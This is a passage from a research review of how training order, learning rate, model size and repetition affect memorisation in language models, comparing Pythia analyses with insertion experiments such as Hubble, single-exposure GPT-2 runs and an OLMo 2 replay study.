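*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker connection with the learning rate in the same six Pythia sizes. The study measured how far each text's update moves the parameters towards their final values. In the 1.4B model this contribution peaked around step 40,000, long after the learning rate had, so the direction of an update evidently matters as well as its size. But this contribution differs from memorisation,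 since an update can bring the model closer to its final state without making it better at predicting the text that caused it. The measure also has to shrink towards the end of training, when the parameters are already close to their final values.

### Model size

Pythia's larger models also had lower peak learning rates. The table combines the rates that Biderman and colleagues list with the correlations that Lesci and colleagues computed between each model's memorisation profile and the 12B model's.

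| Model | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Correlation with the 12B profile |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 6.0 | 0.53 |
| 410M | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.4B | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 6.9B | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| 12B | 1.2 | 1.00 |

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of verbatim memorisation in Pythia, bases causal claims about model size on the fixed data order. The fixed order removes one confounder, but learning rate remains another, because the larger models were generally trained at lower rates. If higher rates increase instantaneous memorisation, the finding that larger models show more of it looks fairly robust, since their lower rates would have reduced it. The finding that memorisation persists longer in larger models is more doubtful, because lower rates should also reduce overwriting.

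Weight decay, which Eichin and colleagues give as 0.01 for Pythia, adds to the problem. By the formula above, it could erase at most about 11% of an early update in the 12B model by step 95,000, but up to about 60% in the 70M model. Part of the difference in persistence may therefore come from the training settings. Comparing the 6.9B and 12B models avoids the problem because they share a peak learning rate, but they differ in size by less than a factor of two. The 410M and 1B models also share a peak rate, but the results omit the 1B model.

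Lesci and colleagues conclude from the correlations that developers could predict memorisation in a large model from a smaller one. The 410M profile correlates at 0.80 with the 12B profile, so it accounts for 64% of the variance. They suggest that the two smallest models are worse predictors because their training was unstable. The 70M model has no detectable persistent memorisation, so most of its profile is noise, which may be enough to explain its lower correlation without instability. The correlations also compare only the shapes of the profiles, so predicting how much a 12B model memorises would require a rule for how the effects grow with size.

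Some of the agreement between models may come from the shared sample. All six models saw the same texts in the same order, and the estimates for each macro-batch use the same 100 sequences in every model. If one sample happens to contain texts that become easier unusually fast, or that come mostly from just before the checkpoint, its estimates will be too high in every model. These errors would raise the correlations even if the underlying effects were unrelated.

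### Other runs and other models

Repeated training runs could show how much of a profile depends on one data order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, with different starting parameters and differently packed data. They mention that researchers have used the original suite to study memorisation, but nobody appears to have published memorisation profiles for the new runs, or for any model family other than Pythia. The new runs could only partly answer the question, because they use the Pile with its duplicates and stop at sizes where persistent memorisation is relatively weak. Two of the ten 410M runs, counting the original, also had sudden spikes in their loss, so instability is not confined to the smallest models.

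*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also supports the recency effect. To detect whether one model derives from another, it correlates the log-likelihoods that a model gives to training texts with the order of those texts in training. The 6.9B Pythia model tended to give later texts higher probability. For the same texts, the correlation was near zero under a separately trained model of the same size that had seen the data in another order, which rules out the possibility that the later texts were simply easier to predict.

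The researchers then tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. In all but six, a correlation this strong with the original model's training order would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million trials. So traces of the order usually survive further training. The test does not estimate how much a model memorised from each batch, so it cannot replace a memorisation profile.

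### Why Biderman and colleagues found no effect of order

Biderman and colleagues had also expected models to memorise later texts more, but found no sign of this. They prompted Pythia with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and classed the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. For the 12B model, they counted the memorised sequences in each successive group of 512 and compared the distribution of these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant rate. The fit was very good, and they concluded that training order has little impact on memorisation.

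Lesci and colleagues plausibly attribute the disagreement to differences in metrics and statistical methods. An average gain of 0.04 per token makes a 32-token continuation about 3.6 times more probable, but if its original probability was one in a million, the model will still not reproduce it. The extraction test also counts strings that a model would complete without having trained on them, and their number should not depend on training order.

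Repetition probably matters too. According to Eichin and colleagues, most sequences that Pythia reproduces verbatim occur many times in the data. Even the deduplicated Pile contains repeated passages, because the developers removed only near-copies of whole documents. If copies of a passage occur throughout training, the position of any one copy hardly affects the result.

A good Poisson fit is weak evidence against a gradual trend. The fit depends only on how often each count occurs, so shuffling the groups would not change it. If the expected count rose steadily from 4.5 to 5.5 over training, the variance of the counts would be about 5.08 instead of 5, a difference too small to notice in a plot. Comparing the two halves of training would reveal the trend, because their average counts would differ by 0.5, with a standard error below 0.01 across the 286,000 groups.

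The two results are compatible because training order can affect the average log-likelihood of a batch while having little effect on the number of passages a model can reproduce verbatim. The recommendations also overlap. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing sensitive texts at the start of training, but only so that developers can notice memorisation before the run ends.

### Which rare texts survive

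Averages over macro-batches cannot explain why a model can recite one text after a few exposures and not another. Eichin and colleagues studied this with four groups of 32 sequences. The final model can reproduce the sequences in two of the groups, which are called "recited" if they occur more than five times in the data and "recollected" if they occur up to five times. The other two groups cover the same ranges of repetition but contain sequences the model cannot reproduce. They excluded code and texts with internal repetition.

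In the 1B model, the average loss on recited sequences diverged from that of the comparison groups by step 256. The loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Eichin and colleagues take this as evidence that much memorisation happens very early. But if a text has five copies at random positions in the first pass, the chance that the model has seen any of them by step 1,000 is only about 5%, so most of the early gap for recollected sequences probably has another source, such as near-copies or more predictable wording. The researchers chose these texts because the final model could reproduce them, which favours texts that were easy to predict from the start. A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract such a gap.

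Eichin and colleagues explain survival by the directions of parameter updates. Training on a text should move the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on it, but the optimiser rescales the step for each parameter, so the match is imperfect. They measure the match as a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For most of training, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the comparison groups. An update of a given size therefore lowers the loss more on sequences that the model ends up memorising.

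As the previous section described, updates from other data undo the memorisation of recited texts but not of recollected ones, which would explain why only recited texts need repetition. This does not explain why the model fails to memorise most other rare texts, because those updates have almost no net effect on them either. The main remaining difference between these texts and recollected ones is the gap between 0.25 and 0.18. The update measurements do help to predict memorisation. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss correctly sorted 84.4% of the 128 sequences into memorised and not memorised. Adding the update measurements raised this to 90.6%, or eight more sequences. In the 6.9B model, where loss alone was less informative, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

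The same analysis offers some independent support for the finding that larger models forget less. Eichin and colleagues report that the opposing influence of other data and weight decay in the lower layers weakens as models grow. A cosine does not depend on the size of an update, so the larger models' lower learning rates do not produce this pattern directly, but they may have affected it by changing the course of training.

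## Experiments that insert or withhold text

In Pythia, a random shuffle determined when the model trained on each text, and nobody controlled how often a passage occurred. In an insertion experiment, researchers choose the texts, the number of copies and the training steps, and leave out comparable texts. If they choose the inserted texts at random, the inserted and omitted texts would on average have followed the same trend without the insertion. Lesci and colleagues have to assume these parallel trends for their validation set.

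### Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2026) trained language models in pairs. Both models in a pair have the same architecture and base data, but the "perturbed" model also trains on inserted texts, such as book passages, invented biographies and questions from standard test sets. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), with and without the inserted texts. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 base documents that matched an inserted text.

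They also tested whether they could tell from a model's loss which texts it was trained on, and reported the result as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen omitted one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the AUC for passages from rarely downloaded books, in models trained on 500 billion tokens.

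| Copies | 8B perturbed | 8B standard | 1B perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.504 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

For passages that the 8B model saw once, the AUC of 0.539 is close to chance. This probably overstates the effect, because the standard model reaches 0.522 without having trained on any of the passages. The single-copy passages apparently happened to be a little easier to predict than the omitted ones. For the invented biographies, the perturbed model reaches 0.538 and the standard model 0.489, so a single exposure seems to have had more effect there.

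An average effect can be real even when detection of single texts is close to chance. In the earlier invented example, difference-in-differences could just about detect an effect of 30 nats across 100 texts. If log-likelihoods were normally distributed, the AUC for detecting single texts in that example would be only about 0.517.

Wei and colleagues found that the larger Hubble model memorises more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, across all their tasks. Both models used the same peak learning rate and weight decay, which avoids a problem with Pythia, where larger models generally had lower learning rates.

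### The six timing runs

To study how the timing of insertion matters, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, or 48,000 steps. Four of them received all the inserted texts within a single quarter of training, a different quarter for each model. The other two received them in the first or the second half.

According to the paper's main text, when the texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. The claim in the caption to the detailed results is only that models with early insertion do worse on the memorisation tests than models with late insertion. When the texts were inserted only in the last quarter, the final model memorised more and could reproduce more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose insertions were spread over the whole run.

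For texts with 256 copies, Wei and colleagues plot the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages and how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to a sentence it trained on than to a paraphrase. Across checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, both measures rise while the copies are appearing in the training data, peak when the last ones have appeared and then decline.

Copies inserted in the last quarter were both more recent and closer together than copies spread evenly over the run, so comparing these two conditions does not separate the effects of recency and spacing. The 256 copies were about 47 steps apart on average when inserted within 12,000 steps, against 188 when spread over the whole run. Comparing the first quarter with the last avoids this problem because the spacing is the same. The learning rate was near its peak for most of the first quarter and fell from about a quarter of its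 peak to a tenth during the last. The late texts were memorised more strongly even though each update was smaller, which suggests that the amount of training after insertion matters a great deal.

The whole project used about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours. Training a 1B-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took about 1,130 GPU-hours, so the six timing runs account for roughly 6,800.

### Single exposures

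Hubble's clearest results come from texts with many copies, while the Pythia profiles concern a single use of each sequence. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of one exposure directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, one for each combination of eight random seeds and four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate peaked. The replacement contained a 194-token passage about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, a similar passage about an invented pianist, or random characters. They replaced nothing in the fourth condition. For each seed, the four models had identical parameters until that step.

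For each of the two prose passages, Speck and Shepard compared the models trained on it with those trained on the other. Fifty steps after insertion, the gain was 0.039 nats per token for the passage about the invented pianist and 0.044 for the one about the real drummer, with the same sign for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the estimates were 0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither differed significantly from zero.

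The strength of this evidence for forgetting depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. At the final step it was 0.025 nats for the pianist passage and 0.079 nats for the drummer passage. The experiment would probably have detected the pianist effect if it had persisted in full, but could have missed it if only half had remained. It could have missed the drummer effect even if all of it had persisted, so the evidence that the models lost what they had learned comes mainly from the pianist passage.

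The shape of the decay is also unknown. Speck and Shepard report the passage gain only before insertion, 50 steps after it and at the end. They kept checkpoints from steps 299 and 5,049, which could fill part of the gap. They also tracked the difference in training loss between models with and without an insertion. This peaked at about 0.01 near step 300 and fell to about 0.0015 by the end, but it measures how far the two runs diverged on other text, not how well a model retained the passage.

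Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had far more texts. They repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting from the official checkpoint and using the official data order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair they inserted. The released official run, which trained on neither, served as the control. If $\tau(d)$ is a document's mean log-likelihood per token in the new run minus that in the official run, their estimate is

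$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}}) - \tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big]$$

This is also a difference-in-differences, with the official run in place of an earlier checkpoint. In 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.022 nats per token. Scientific papers left out of the new run still gained 0.042 nats, because that run contained other papers like them. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their partners, so comparing the two runs without subtracting the partners' gain would have nearly tripled the estimate for papers.

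### Comparison with the Pythia profiles

The studies differ in the texts, the number of exposures and the comparison they use.

| Study | Models | Texts | Exposures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesci and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 12B | Random training sequences | One in the first pass | Validation texts in the same run |
| Wei and colleagues | Hubble, 1B and 8B | Passages, biographies, test questions | 0 to 256 | Omitted texts and a standard model |
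| Speck and Shepard | GPT-2, 124M | Two written passages | One | Models given the other passage |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1B | Mainly papers, Wikipedia pages, forum posts | Mostly one, up to 32 | Omitted partners and the official run |

The effect sizes are hard to compare. An invented biography full of random identifiers gives a model more to memorise than an average web page. A sequence also has more influence in a batch of 256 than in Pythia's batches of 1,024, and Hubble's accuracy and extraction scores cannot be converted into average log-likelihoods. Banaei and colleagues' results partly help to compare single and repeated exposures, because the effect in their run grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, though Hubble goes up to 256.

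Hubble supports the Pythia result on recency and extends it to verbatim reproduction. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the time of insertion was only weakly related to the effect at the end of training, probably because the learning rate fell linearly to zero, so that the last texts inserted had little effect to begin with, even though little of it was overwritten. In the main Pythia analysis and in Hubble, the learning rate was still well above zero at the end. This fits the view that the recency effect depends on the learning-rate schedule, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

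The model-size result is better supported than it was with Pythia alone, at least for memorisation at the end of training. It is still unknown whether larger models also forget more slowly, because all six timing runs used 1B models. The small GPT-2 models do not help much here, because the smallest effects in the Pythia profiles, around 0.01 nats per token, are below both final detection limits in the GPT-2 experiment.

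All four studies found signs of forgetting, but their results differ on how much remains. In Pythia's larger models, the average effect levelled off above zero. In OLMo 2, documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their highest measured effect. Wei and colleagues found no remaining memorisation of Hubble's first-quarter texts, although they describe their tests as lower bounds. Training settings may explain part of the difference. Hubble's weight decay was 0.1, ten times Pythia's. By the formula in the previous section, it could erase nearly half of an update made at the end of the first quarter, compared with at most 17% for any update in the 1.4B Pythia model by step 95,000.

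### Testing the estimator against an experiment

No published study appears to have combined difference-in-differences over checkpoints with controlled insertion in the same training run. With Hubble, a researcher could take the texts that a perturbed model saw exactly once, group them by the checkpoint interval in which they occurred, and apply the estimator used on Pythia, with the omitted texts in place of the validation set.

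The standard model gives a second estimate that does not need the earlier checkpoint. Writing $\bar Y_c(0)$ for the mean log-likelihood of the omitted texts, and marking the standard model "std", it is

$$\hat\tau^{\,\mathrm{pair}}_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y^{\,\mathrm{std}}_c(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(0)-\bar Y^{\,\mathrm{std}}_c(0)\big)$$

Random assignment makes both estimates unbiased, apart from interference between texts, so they should agree within sampling error. The researcher could then replace the omitted texts with a validation set from another source. Any systematic change in the first estimate would show how much error comes from using a different source. Nobody can check this error in Pythia at the end of training.

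Precision would be the main difficulty. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 single-copy texts of each type, which may leave only about 40 for each of the 24 checkpoint intervals, so the analysis would have to combine types or intervals. It should also leave out a test set called ELLie, because many ELLie questions share their first sentence, and random assignment put some of these in the inserted group and others in the omitted group. The perturbed models then answered more than half of the omitted questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none.

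The same test could be run with OLMo 2. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 matching checkpoints of both runs, and they plan to release the checkpoints and log-probabilities.

### Observation or experiment?

Wei and colleagues argue that studies of existing models do not require training a new model, but can measure memorisation precisely only where training happened to randomise something. They count Lesci and colleagues' study as one such case, and consider most other causal quantities impossible to estimate without an experiment. For example, a model may have memorised a sentence because it is simple or because the training data repeat it, and the two explanations are hard to separate after training. Lesci and colleagues' study does fit this description for the timing of texts, which the shuffle randomised. However, the number of copies of each text was not randomised, and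 the Pythia validation set was not a random sample of the deduplicated training data.

A publisher cannot use Hubble to measure how much an already released model retained from its books. Hubble's results only suggest what to expect from similar texts and training settings. Experiments are also expensive, but less so if researchers start from a saved checkpoint. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continues training from one checkpoint twice, once with the original data and once with inserted sequences. Banaei and colleagues needed only one new run for their main comparison because the control already existed.

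Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue for observational methods because developers cannot retrain a model for every decision and often have to learn from records of past choices. They do not cite Lesci and colleagues and mention memorisation only in passing, but difference-in-differences on saved checkpoints is the kind of method they recommend. They also distinguish whether the data can reveal an effect under stated assumptions from how precisely a researcher can estimate it. In these terms, scoring more Pythia sequences would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct a failure of parallel trends.

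In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how behaviour develops during training instead of examining only finished models, and they present memorisation as a success for this approach. They say that Lesci and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues used better methods to confirm the recency effect that the Pythia developers had predicted but not found. Stella Biderman led the Pythia project and Mohammad Aflah Khan worked on Hubble, so both are partly assessing their own work.

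The account is slightly oversimplified, because the original test measured verbatim reproduction and the later studies measured likelihoods. Hubble's last-quarter run is closer to the original prediction because it increased verbatim reproduction, though with texts that appeared up to 256 times in training.
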